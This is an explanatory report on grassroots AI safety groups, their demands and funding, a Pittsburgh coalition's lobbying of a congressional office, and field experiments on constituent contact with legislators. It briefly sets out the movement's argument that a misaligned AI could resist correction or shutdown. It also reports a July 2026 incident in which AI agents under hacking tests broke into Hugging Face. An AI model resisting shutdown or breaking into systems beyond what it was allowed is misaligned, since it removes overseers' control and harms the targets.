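# Grassroots AI Safety Groups and Their Part in Passing AI Policy

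## What are grassroots AI safety groups, and what do they want?

Grassroots AI safety groups are associations of citizens who press governments and companies to limit, slow or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One of the earliest, PauseAI, began in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Others followed, many of them in the United States. By late 2026, their demands ranged from holding AI companies responsible for harm to banning the most powerful systems internationally.

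In a grassroots group, local volunteers do most of the work. An astroturf campaign looks like a citizens' movement, but a company or donor with a stake in the outcome runs or pays for it. Many organisations fall between the two, with real volunteers, paid staff and a few large donors.

Many of the groups say their main reason to act is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Their argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every mental task. Developers train their systems on data instead of writing out the behaviour they want, and nobody yet has a dependable way to check that a trained system has the aims its makers intended. A system with the wrong aims that was more capable than its supervisors might stop them from correcting it or switching it off, and might then pursue those aims regardless of what happened to people.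 The groups say competition makes this worse because a company that stops to be careful loses ground to one that doesn't. At a rally in San Francisco in November 2026, a former software engineer told the news agency AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, its rival OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would, according to a Greek version of the agency's report, enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

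Some people in the movement accept only part of this. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped start the American group Humans First, never believed that AI would lead to collective ruin. He told the AI policy newsletter Transformer that he thought the warnings were exaggerated but compelling enough to build a social movement on (*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*).

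### From the inside game to public campaigning

Until about 2023, people with these worries rarely took them to the public. They did safety research at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), took government posts, or wrote for think tanks. This is the inside game, which works through experts and private access to officials, as opposed to the outside game, which works through public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with helping to bring about transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

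Temperament played a part too. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, has said that her protests stay small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Others objected on principle, and still did in 2025. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement would fall for simple slogans and promote misguided or unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expected an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to run into trouble over facts, such as the water use of data centers. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, replied that technical people underestimate what the public can understand, though she found the fear of political polarisation more reasonable.

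In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, and two months later PauseAI took up the idea in street protests.

Later events strengthened the case for going public, though they don't explain why it began. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its Act. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to back candidates who favour the industry. It is a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate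 campaigners had learned decades ago not to trust industry, while some people in AI safety still sorted AI companies into good guys and bad guys.

Public opinion already leaned toward the campaigners' position. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how anyone votes. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and much public campaigning on AI is meant to raise it among people who already agree.

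### The groups

Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a software firm on hold to found PauseAI. The group asks for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that they are safe, and for an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Members write to politicians, hand out leaflets, run stalls and hold small protests. The local organisations have considerable independence. A 2025 overview by two volunteers, Ben and Severin, already listed PauseAI US as a separate entity. Supporters dislike the label "anti-AI". Several said so in comments on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, where one commenter described most members as techno-optimists.

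According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law in direct actions and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work humans do). Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

ControlAI, founded in 2023, grew out of the AI startup Conjecture and is the most professional of the campaigning organisations. Its staff write to legislators to ask for a meeting and then a public statement. It holds no demonstrations. When Ben and Severin wrote, staff running a pilot in Britain had spoken with 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, and 31 had agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence. Volunteers mainly help by using ControlAI's templates to write to their own representatives. Encode, an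 organisation of school and university students with local chapters, also works on legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, but the bill never became law.

The newer groups appeared as AI became a subject of ordinary politics. Late in 2025 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable to inform and organise the public about AI's large-scale risks. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office that September, went on to lead Stop the AI Race. The group's demands have changed quickly. In March 2026 it demanded only that the head of each AI company publicly commit to pausing if every other laboratory does the same. SFist, in *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday Outside Anthropic's* (2026), objected that Chinese companies would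 have to agree as well, which seemed impossible, and that the organisers had not explained what a pause would accomplish. The group made the same demand when it marched again in July, according to *'Stop AI Race'* (Financial Express, 2026). By September Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, was calling on San Francisco's mayor and its board of supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. Two months later the group wanted the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, and announced rallies in about 20 cities around the world.

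Humans First began inside the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. Two CAIS staff members incorporated it in California in January 2026, and it launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left and a right wing. In April it became a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Kremer explained to the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. The group has since turned to opposing data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

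Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates also founded in January 2026, has a longer-term plan. It wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take executive action on AI in early 2029. It is recruiting in states likely to vote early in the primaries, where candidates are still forming their positions and volunteers can question them in person. The group sets out three rules in its announcement (Humans in Control, 2026): AI should help people and not replace them, companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and nobody should build AI that people cannot control. It eventually wants an agreement that no company or country will develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, took over as director in August.

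### Forms and demands

The groups are organised differently, which affects what they can ask for. A protest group with one leader can change its demand within weeks, as Trazzi's did. A network such as PauseAI gives its local organisations a common demand and leaves much of the work to them. An independent city coalition, such as Pittsburgh's, brings together existing local organisations, which have to find something they can all support. National organisations such as Humans in Control pay staff to recruit volunteers, while ControlAI's professionals do most of the lobbying themselves.

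The demands are easy to confuse. A transparency law makes a company publish how it tests its models and what it does about dangerous results. Liability makes it pay when its product causes harm. Both leave the company free to build what it likes. A pause stops development until some condition holds, while a ban has no built-in end. A treaty could extend either one across borders, which is why the same group may call for both a pause and a treaty. The Arabic news site Elbadil reported that at a protest in San Francisco in November 2026, a representative of a newer group, Ban RSI, asked for something narrower, a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems develop their own abilities (*احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم*, 2026).

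| Group | Form | Main demand | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | International network of local organisations | Temporary pause on the most powerful general systems | National governments, together |
| ControlAI | Professional lobbying group with volunteers | No development of superintelligence | Legislatures and governments |
| Encode | Student organisation with chapters | Safety laws such as SB 1047 | State and national legislatures |
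| Stop AI | Protest group | Permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Governments |
| Stop the AI Race | Protest group | Conditional pause; later a US–China treaty | Company heads; later two presidents |
| Humans First | National conservative organisation | Government approval before release; no new data centers | US president; local authorities |
| Humans in Control | National organisation building chapters | Responsibility for harm; later a treaty | Next US president, then other states |

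A city council or state legislature could grant few of these demands in full. A volunteer who wants a treaty but is lobbying a state senator must settle for something smaller, or hope that local action adds to pressure elsewhere.

### Who pays, and who does the work

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition shows why the label "grassroots" needs checking. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on chatbots and children. The child advocacy group Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative, which would let Californians vote directly on a law, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their texts into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to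 estimate users' ages, banned advertising targeted at children and given parents more control, according to Common Sense Media's announcement (2026). The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue.

By then the partners had put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature, and the new coalition formed to support that effort. In March it asked child safety organisations to endorse policies such as age verification and limits on advertising to children. Many of its emails did not mention OpenAI's involvement. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, then revealed that OpenAI's lawyers had founded the coalition, as Futurism recounts in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. As of April 2026 OpenAI was its only funder. The company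 had pledged $10 million to promote the act, but it is unclear how much went to the coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. A local television report had described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the coalition, according to a summary by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

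At least two organisations withdrew when they found out. According to a French account, *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children's safety with AI. They may have been sincere. In September 2026 Newsom signed a different measure, SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to alert parents when a child threatens self-harm. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) that OpenAI publicly backed it. Maria Raine, who is suing OpenAI over her son's suicide, also backed it. Because a company and a mother who is suing it can support the same law, a proposal's content is a poor guide to who is behind it, and one has to ask directly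 who is funding it.

Large sums alone don't make a campaign astroturf. The Alliance for a Better Future, whose policy council draws on nine organisations including the Heritage Foundation, planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on protecting children from AI, according to the Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026). The Future of Life Institute put an initial six to seven figures into each of several states, as it announced in *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026). Both sponsors campaign under their own names, but these are paid campaigns, so a count of local volunteer groups should leave them out.

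Humans First is harder to classify. Its critics on the right call it astroturf for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and that funds much AI safety work. CAIS gave the group a start-up loan, which Kremer said in August it had not yet repaid. She would not give the amount. CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. (Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article.) Kremer denies taking any money from Moskovitz. Transformer's reporter also attended a New Jersey protest that Humans First co-hosted. The thirty or so people there included residents who had already been fighting a data center at council meetings, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its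 name. One protest is thin evidence, but donors did not create these residents' opposition, whatever their role in the national office.

The doubt about Humans in Control concerns labour more than money. The group refuses donations from the founders and top executives of frontier developers but accepts them from other employees. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who are then supposed to recruit their own teams. Humans in Control concedes that it is too early to judge whether those teams will keep going without close direction from staff.

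## How does a city group work in practice?

In February 2026 Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition. He worked on it in his spare time for two to six hours a week, and within a few months he was in regular contact with the staff of a local member of the House of Representatives. Almost everything known about how he did this comes from Blair himself, who described the work to encourage people in other cities to copy it and was open about what had gone wrong.

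Blair set out the coalition's purpose that April in an opinion piece for Public Source, a nonprofit Pittsburgh newsroom. The city was about to host the NFL Draft, an American football event, and a local industry coalition called the AI Strike Team was using the occasion to promote Pittsburgh as "the Steel and AI city". Across western Pennsylvania, developers were turning old industrial sites into data centers. Blair objected that all this rested on the assumption that frontier AI should keep accelerating. His nonpartisan coalition, which he insisted was not anti-AI, wanted federal legislation and an international treaty. He hoped it might start a mass movement on the scale of the campaign for nuclear disarmament.

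### Finding members

Blair recruited organisations, whose members live and vote in the district and whose names a congressional office may already know. He wrote a short strategy document for the ones he approached, explaining what the coalition was, what it wanted and how it would run. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh, a branch of a nonpartisan civic association, joined early, and so did the musicians' union. Then recruitment slowed, and Blair says he isn't sure why.

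He may have run out of natural contacts. An orchestra player would usually know people in a musicians' union, and PauseAI's guide for local organisers recommends that anyone struggling to get started go through people they know. A volunteer in another city would probably have to start with whichever union or club they belong to.

Blair had expected to need at least fifteen local organisations before a representative's office would take him seriously. Campaigners elsewhere urged him to start lobbying anyway, and his first meeting convinced him that he needed far fewer. A simple website listing its members gave the coalition enough credibility. He now thinks someone starting from nothing could have a first meeting with an office in about a month.

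Getting a meeting with a legislator may not require even a small coalition. In *I consider myself a middle of the road person on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one volunteer reports getting a 30-minute meeting with a local congresswoman and introductions to a senior US senator and two other members of Congress. The volunteer's main advice is to stop planning and ask. It is hard to know how often such requests fail, because people who never get an answer seldom write about it.

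If one person can get a meeting alone, the coalition's value must be in what it shows the office during the meeting. The League and the union are evidence, though fairly weak, that the worry has spread beyond people who follow AI closely. An organisation can easily lend its name, and an aide looking at the website can't tell how many League members care about AI or even know that the League has joined.

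### Inside the office

Members of Congress have an office in Washington and at least one in their home state or district. Blair advises calling the local office and asking to meet in person, which he thinks makes a better first impression than a video call. He says staff can often find a time within a week, though one local office had still not answered him, which he attributed to staff being busy. A senator's AI aide will be in Washington, so a meeting at the senator's local office is mainly a way to get the aide's contact details and arrange a call.

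PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* gives nearly the opposite advice. It ranks an in-person meeting in Washington first, an online meeting with the Washington office second, and a visit to the district office third, because district staff mostly help constituents with individual problems while the policy staff work in Washington. It also advises volunteers to expect a wait of four to six weeks for a meeting. The difference may depend on who takes the meeting. A district office can see a constituent quickly, but the staff member may have nothing to do with AI policy. Blair's first contact happened to be worried about extinction risk already, but it took another meeting to reach the legislative assistant responsible for AI (an aide who follows a set of subjects for the member).

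Blair made two requests. He first asked the congressman to work towards an international treaty on frontier AI. He supplied a draft as a model, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He stressed that he had no technical background and that policy experts would have to work out the details. Presidents negotiate treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds majority, but the House has no vote, so a representative who agreed to help could do little more than speak up for a treaty and press others to act.

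The second request was more within his power. Blair asked for a resolution expressing the sense of the House or Senate that the United States should coordinate with other countries and work towards a treaty. Any representative can introduce one in the House. It would have no legal force, but Blair thought it might show China that Americans were willing to coordinate, and it would show campaigners which politicians supported them. He left a one-page summary of the risk and made sure he had the staffer's contact details.

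PauseAI's version of the meeting is more scripted. Volunteers spend five minutes of the half hour on introductions, ten on the problem, told partly as a personal story, and five on the request. They use the last ten to ask what the member thinks and what else is happening in Congress. They send a thank-you email straight away and a reminder two weeks later, and try for another meeting after a month or more.

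PauseAI also prefers to ask for support for a particular bill. The bill closest to the movement's aims came only after Blair's meetings. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026). It has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. But it lets a local group ask a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill instead of making a vague request, and anyone can check the result because Congress publishes the names of co-sponsors. Asking could be awkward for the Pittsburgh coalition, because the League and the musicians' union did not join to support a bill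 from two leading progressives with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

### "A top priority"

The first staffer Blair met said he had been urging his boss, a congressman, to take extinction risk more seriously. The congressman had repeatedly replied that he needed to see that it was a top priority for his constituents. This encouraged Blair, who thinks the purpose of local groups is to show that constituents care.

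It is a hard test, however, because the congressman was asking about salience, and AI does much worse on that than on support for slower development. Blair's article in Public Source cites an Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans thought that AI development needed to slow down. In the autumn of 2026 the pollster David Shor found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. That ranking was for AI in general, including jobs, so extinction risk alone would presumably rank lower. On the other hand, AI was about level with crime, which politicians take seriously, so perhaps the congressman would accept less than his words suggest.

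To meet this test, League members and musicians would have to do things that take some effort, such as calling the office, raising AI at public meetings, or telling the congressman that the issue will affect their vote. Adding more organisations to the list of members wouldn't be enough. The coalition next has to organise inside the groups that have already joined. This is much more work than keeping in touch with an aide, and one person probably couldn't do it in two to six hours a week.

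The congressman's answer may have been an excuse. A politician can say the same about almost any subject he would rather avoid, and he apparently didn't say how many calls or letters would be enough. His words are also third-hand, since he spoke to the staffer, who told Blair, who has named neither of them. The staffer had no obvious need to mention arguing with his boss, which makes a brush-off less likely, but aides are also practised at keeping visitors happy. Researchers have run experiments on whether contact from constituents changes what legislators do, and those are better evidence than one office's account.

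### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Blair already had a contact in the congressman's office, so he could send good coverage and analysis while the story was fresh. This led to the meeting with the legislative assistant for AI, where they discussed extinction risk in more depth. The assistant has welcomed his updates since and wants to stay in touch.

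Blair thinks this kind of service is among the most useful things a local volunteer can offer. Legislative assistants cover too many subjects to keep up with AI, and he expects more incidents. The arrangement depends heavily on his choosing carefully what to send, since an aide who repeated an error from one of his emails would probably stop reading them.

The July incident is also the best argument for making contact early, though the advantage may not last. Mowshowitz reports that meetings have become easier for everyone to get, especially since September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. That autumn he arranged to see one representative in Washington, and about six came, with basic questions such as how much time was left. A volunteer in Pittsburgh who had never called the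 office before might have got a meeting that month too. An aide who can now hear from Soares may have less need for a volunteer with a reading list, unless that volunteer can also say what people in Pittsburgh think.

Some lawmakers have not needed a local group to persuade them. Mowshowitz also says that Casar, the co-sponsor of the Sanders bill, became convinced of the extinction risk by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

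### What the coalition has to show for it

When Blair described his work, after the July incident, the coalition had not secured a law or a public statement from the congressman. It had one continuing relationship, with the congressman's office, and Blair was still trying to reach other offices. At two to six hours a week, the six months from February to July come to roughly 50 to 150 hours. That is a manageable amount of time for one volunteer, though it leaves out what it would take to have such a person in every district. Blair calls the relationship a strong sign that the effort will produce results. That seems too optimistic, because staff can be friendly for years while their member of Congress does nothing, and Blair himself says that his results are early and come from a single case.

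Even a public statement would be hard to credit to him. On September 17, 2026, at an AI summit in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, called on the federal government to regulate the AI industry and said this would require international leadership, according to WPSU's *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development* (2026). The coalition had been asking for much the same thing in the same city since the spring, but nobody has reported a link between them, and the governor had many other reasons to speak. The heads of AI companies were asking for rules, Coxon's warning had been in the news for a week, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to produce an AI agenda, and Shapiro was reportedly considering a run for president. He also said he was "not a doomer", which someone persuaded by Blair's one-page summary would be unlikely to say. To claim a result, the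 coalition would need more specific evidence, such as a resolution that used its wording or an aide willing to say publicly that its visits had mattered.

### A PauseAI chapter

Pittsburgh had a PauseAI group before Blair's coalition formed. In August 2025 the group held a free two-hour meeting at the city's main library, where people could meet other members and write to officials (PauseAI Pittsburgh, *Stand with Humanity*, 2025). After Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, it called a vigil in a public square. The event page, PauseAIPGH's *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil*, lists one attendee, though others may have come without registering. Recruitment is the main difficulty for a chapter like this, because it has to find people one at a time and then keep them, whereas Blair could draw on the members of existing organisations.

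PauseAI's organising guide mostly covers how to start a local group and plan a campaign. A new organiser sets up a chat group, links it to PauseAI's online community and looks for a partner. They then write a campaign plan by working backwards from a goal. In the sample plan, the goal is for the local representative and both senators to publicly support a treaty halting frontier AI development. The group aims to publish 10 opinion pieces or letters in local newspapers, generate 50 phone calls and 50 letters to congressional offices, hold public events and meet with the offices directly. The plan is based on the stated assumption that politicians are more likely to respond to a cause when it is highly visible and the public is pressing them.

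Volunteers then take on roles. One might write to newspapers and keep in touch with local journalists, while others speak at other groups' meetings, arrange the letters and congressional visits, or plan events. They meet for about an hour, anywhere from weekly to monthly, and each says what they will do before the next meeting. The organiser also sees them individually to find out what they enjoy, so that people who like protests aren't stuck writing articles. A sign helps when the group meets inside a building, because a surprising number of newcomers go home if they can't find the table.

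PauseAI expects some volunteers to lose interest whatever the organiser does. It recommends holding social events, giving volunteers a real say in decisions, and recruiting continuously rather than only at the start.

A chapter asks more of its volunteers than the coalition asks of its member organisations, but it should produce activity that an office can count. The sample targets are illustrative and modest. An average House district has about 760,000 residents, so 50 letters would be about one for every 15,000, and the plan spreads them over three offices. PauseAI responds that so few people contact Congress that those who do have an outsized effect. If that is right, a working chapter could supply what Blair's congressman said he was missing. A chapter would take longer to set up, but the two designs could easily work side by side in one city, with the coalition maintaining the relationship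 with the office and the chapter organising the letters.

Chapters also depend partly on a parent organisation. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* noted that local chapters mostly run themselves, but asked what PauseAI had told their organisers about having money only until October. One would-be organiser applied to PauseAI US to start a chapter and had heard nothing after more than a month, whereas Blair needed nobody's approval.

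### The AI Outreach Playbook

The *AI Outreach Playbook*, meant for people who would never join a chapter, gives instructions for seven kinds of local outreach, most of which one person can do alone. According to its volunteer page, *Get Involved*, standing with a sign takes 15 to 30 minutes, and leaving flyers around town or hosting a small discussion takes an hour or two. Running a booth at an event takes half a day, and whoever does it becomes a "City Lead" and agrees to send a report afterwards. Volunteers can also post online or have a conversation, which the Playbook rates as zero effort. The seventh kind is contact with institutions, up to briefing a city council.

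Volunteers don't have to believe in extinction risk. They must not debate people, endorse candidates or improvise statistics. If someone is sceptical, volunteers reply that they aren't there to convince anyone. The AI Safety Awareness Foundation takes a similar approach to public workshops. It supplies the slides and training, and says in its call for volunteers that local facilitators need no prior knowledge of AI.

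Outreach of this kind will probably raise awareness and produce a record of the questions people ask, which the Playbook's organisers want to use to improve their message. It will do little to meet the congressman's test, because someone who takes a flyer in a coffee shop may never think about the issue again. It might still help a chapter or coalition find members, if volunteers tell people that one exists.

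Briefing a council is different because a council can vote. The council in Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence in November 2026, although Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, concedes that the city can't enforce it yet, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Rollo was already worried about AI and knew what he wanted the council to do. A volunteer who followed the Playbook's rules would give councilmembers information and leave them to come up with a law themselves.

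## Does contact from constituents change what lawmakers do?

Contact from constituents changed votes in at least two American state legislatures. Political scientists found this through field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen legislators and leaves the others alone, so a later difference between the two groups was probably caused by the campaign. Those experiments were about smoking and school bullying. None of them tested the effect of what Max Blair's congressman in Pittsburgh asked for, evidence that extinction risk is a top priority for his voters. Whether the results apply to AI depends on why the contact worked.

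### Why a call might matter

Legislators may respond to calls because they learn from them what constituents think. They often don't know their constituents' views on a bill, and some would vote in line with those views if they did. If this explanation is right, contact should matter most on subjects the office seldom hears about, and the first few calls should have nearly all the effect. Contact should also be able to move a legislator in either direction, depending on what people in the district want.

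A visitor can also help an office by doing work its staff have no time for. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff called this a "legislative subsidy" in 2006. In their theory, lobbyists mostly supply research, drafts and political intelligence to legislators who already agree with them, and those legislators then get more done. Lobbying can therefore have an effect without changing anyone's position. The effect would show up in how much work an ally puts into a bill, often long before a vote.

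Contact also carries an implied threat, because someone who bothers to call may vote on the issue or give money to an opponent. If legislators respond for this reason, fifty callers should worry them more than five, and legislators in marginal seats should respond most, especially close to an election.

### Votes won by e-mail and telephone

In a 2009 study, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University examined a New Hampshire campaign in which supporters of a smoking bill e-mailed some state legislators and not others. According to *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the campaign raised the share voting for the bill by 20 percentage points, with an average of only three e-mails per legislator. In his conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan suggested that phone calls might work better still, because legislators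 tell pollsters that they pay more attention to calls and visits than to e-mail.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested the effect of constituents' phone calls in Michigan. In 2011 a coalition there was campaigning for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office immediately. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 over two weeks. Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the final bill, or roughly one extra vote for every eight legislators targeted. At 22 calls each, that is about 180 calls per extra vote.

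Extra calls didn't help, and the 65-call group did slightly worse than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most bills that a handful of calls is enough. He also found no sign that legislators in competitive districts responded more. Both results fit the idea that calls inform legislators about public opinion better than the idea that calls make them afraid of losing their seats. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, and dividing them into small groups leaves little chance of detecting such differences.

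The Michigan callers were real constituents, but they weren't organised volunteers. Many had presumably never thought of calling until the firm rang them, and their legislators had no obvious way of knowing that. Bergan describes a call as a sign of how committed a constituent is to an issue. But much of the effort behind these calls came from the firm, and a company that opposed AI regulation could buy the same service.

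A third experiment involved no callers. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. Nobody had lobbied or threatened them, so this is the cleanest evidence that ignorance of public opinion affects votes. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, estimated that the true effect was nearly twice as large after accounting for legislators sharing the results with colleagues. Coppock (2016) then reported a coding error in that reanalysis, so the larger figure is best ignored, but the original finding doesn't depend on it.

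### What congressional offices do with the messages

Members of Congress hear from far more people than state legislators do. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), based on interviews with 18 senior congressional staff, reports that staff record messages in a database and tally the opinions on each issue, so they learn about the people who write in. They rarely use polls on policy, so a group that paid for a New Mexico-style survey of its district might find the congressman's office less interested than a state legislator's. They also tend to discount or ignore the mass campaigns that advocacy groups organise online.

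When an office has heard nothing about a bill, staff often ask organised groups for their views. "We want to hear from somebody," one legislative director said. This helps an alliance of known local organisations more than separate individuals, because an aide already knows whom to call at a group like the League of Women Voters. A 2011 Congressional Management Foundation survey found that the vast majority of staff said a constituent who represents other constituents has at least some influence on an undecided member. That isn't strong evidence, since few aides would tell a surveyor that visitors make no difference.

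Senior congressional staff also systematically misjudge opinion in their own districts and states, even on a subject as prominent as health care, according to a survey published in 2019 by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off. If aides misjudge opinion on health care, they are unlikely to judge it well on AI. A local group could correct them, but it could also mislead them, because fifty constituents who contact an office with worries about extinction may not share the views of the rest of the district.

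Campaign donations affect who gets to meet senior officials. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of the offices about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment did not measure what donors gained from the meetings. Still, volunteers who say only that they live in the district should expect to meet a junior aide.

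### When outsiders bring the facts

AI volunteers spend much of these meetings explaining things, so experiments on giving legislators information matter to them at least as much as experiments on calls. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists gave policy research to randomly chosen legislators and won no measurable support.

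One of the lobbyists was much like a grassroots campaigner. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern in a Southeastern state who knew many of the legislators and lobbied for veterans out of conviction. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four bills. These legislators were no more likely to cosponsor the bills (add their names as public supporters) than legislators whom nobody had briefed. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators and raised their support by about 4 percentage points. Camp and colleagues think that legislators trusted the staffer more because he was nonpartisan and worked for them.

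The other three experiments took place in a Northeastern state, each with around 200 legislators. Lobbyists for colleges sent one-page briefings or e-mails about student aid and building grants, and asked for a supportive tweet. Hardly any legislators tweeted, and in the last experiment none did, whether or not the lobbyist had written to them. Two of the experiments covered the same issues in successive years, which made it possible to test whether repeated contact increased support. Legislators who got the research in both years publicly supported the programmes 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who never got it.

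These null results have limits. Tweets may miss much of a lobbyist's influence, since a legislator can help a lobbyist without mentioning it in public. The veteran's part of the study covered fewer than a hundred decisions, so chance could have hidden an effect as large as the staffer's. The bills were also largely finished when the lobbyists arrived, whereas the subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe should matter most while a sympathetic legislator is still deciding what to write. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that a volunteer with good facts can win over uncommitted legislators late in the process, but they don't show whether that volunteer can help a legislator who already agrees with them.

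Camp and colleagues also summarise two related experiments. In one, by Alan Yan, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not affect state legislators' votes, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbying legislators' aides in the capitol building had no effect, but taking the aides to dinner raised public support from the legislators they worked for by 12 percentage points.

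### Do legislators fear the voters?

The evidence for the implied threat of losing votes is weaker than campaigners usually assume. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators, on 33 laws in 10 states, with what voters in each legislator's district wanted. The two matched 66% of the time. A legislator's own ideology explained most of the votes, and the match was not reliably closer where elections were competitive or the media paid more attention. The voters' views came from referendums, which are usually about laws people have heard of, so a legislator has even less to fear on a subject that voters rank as low as AI.

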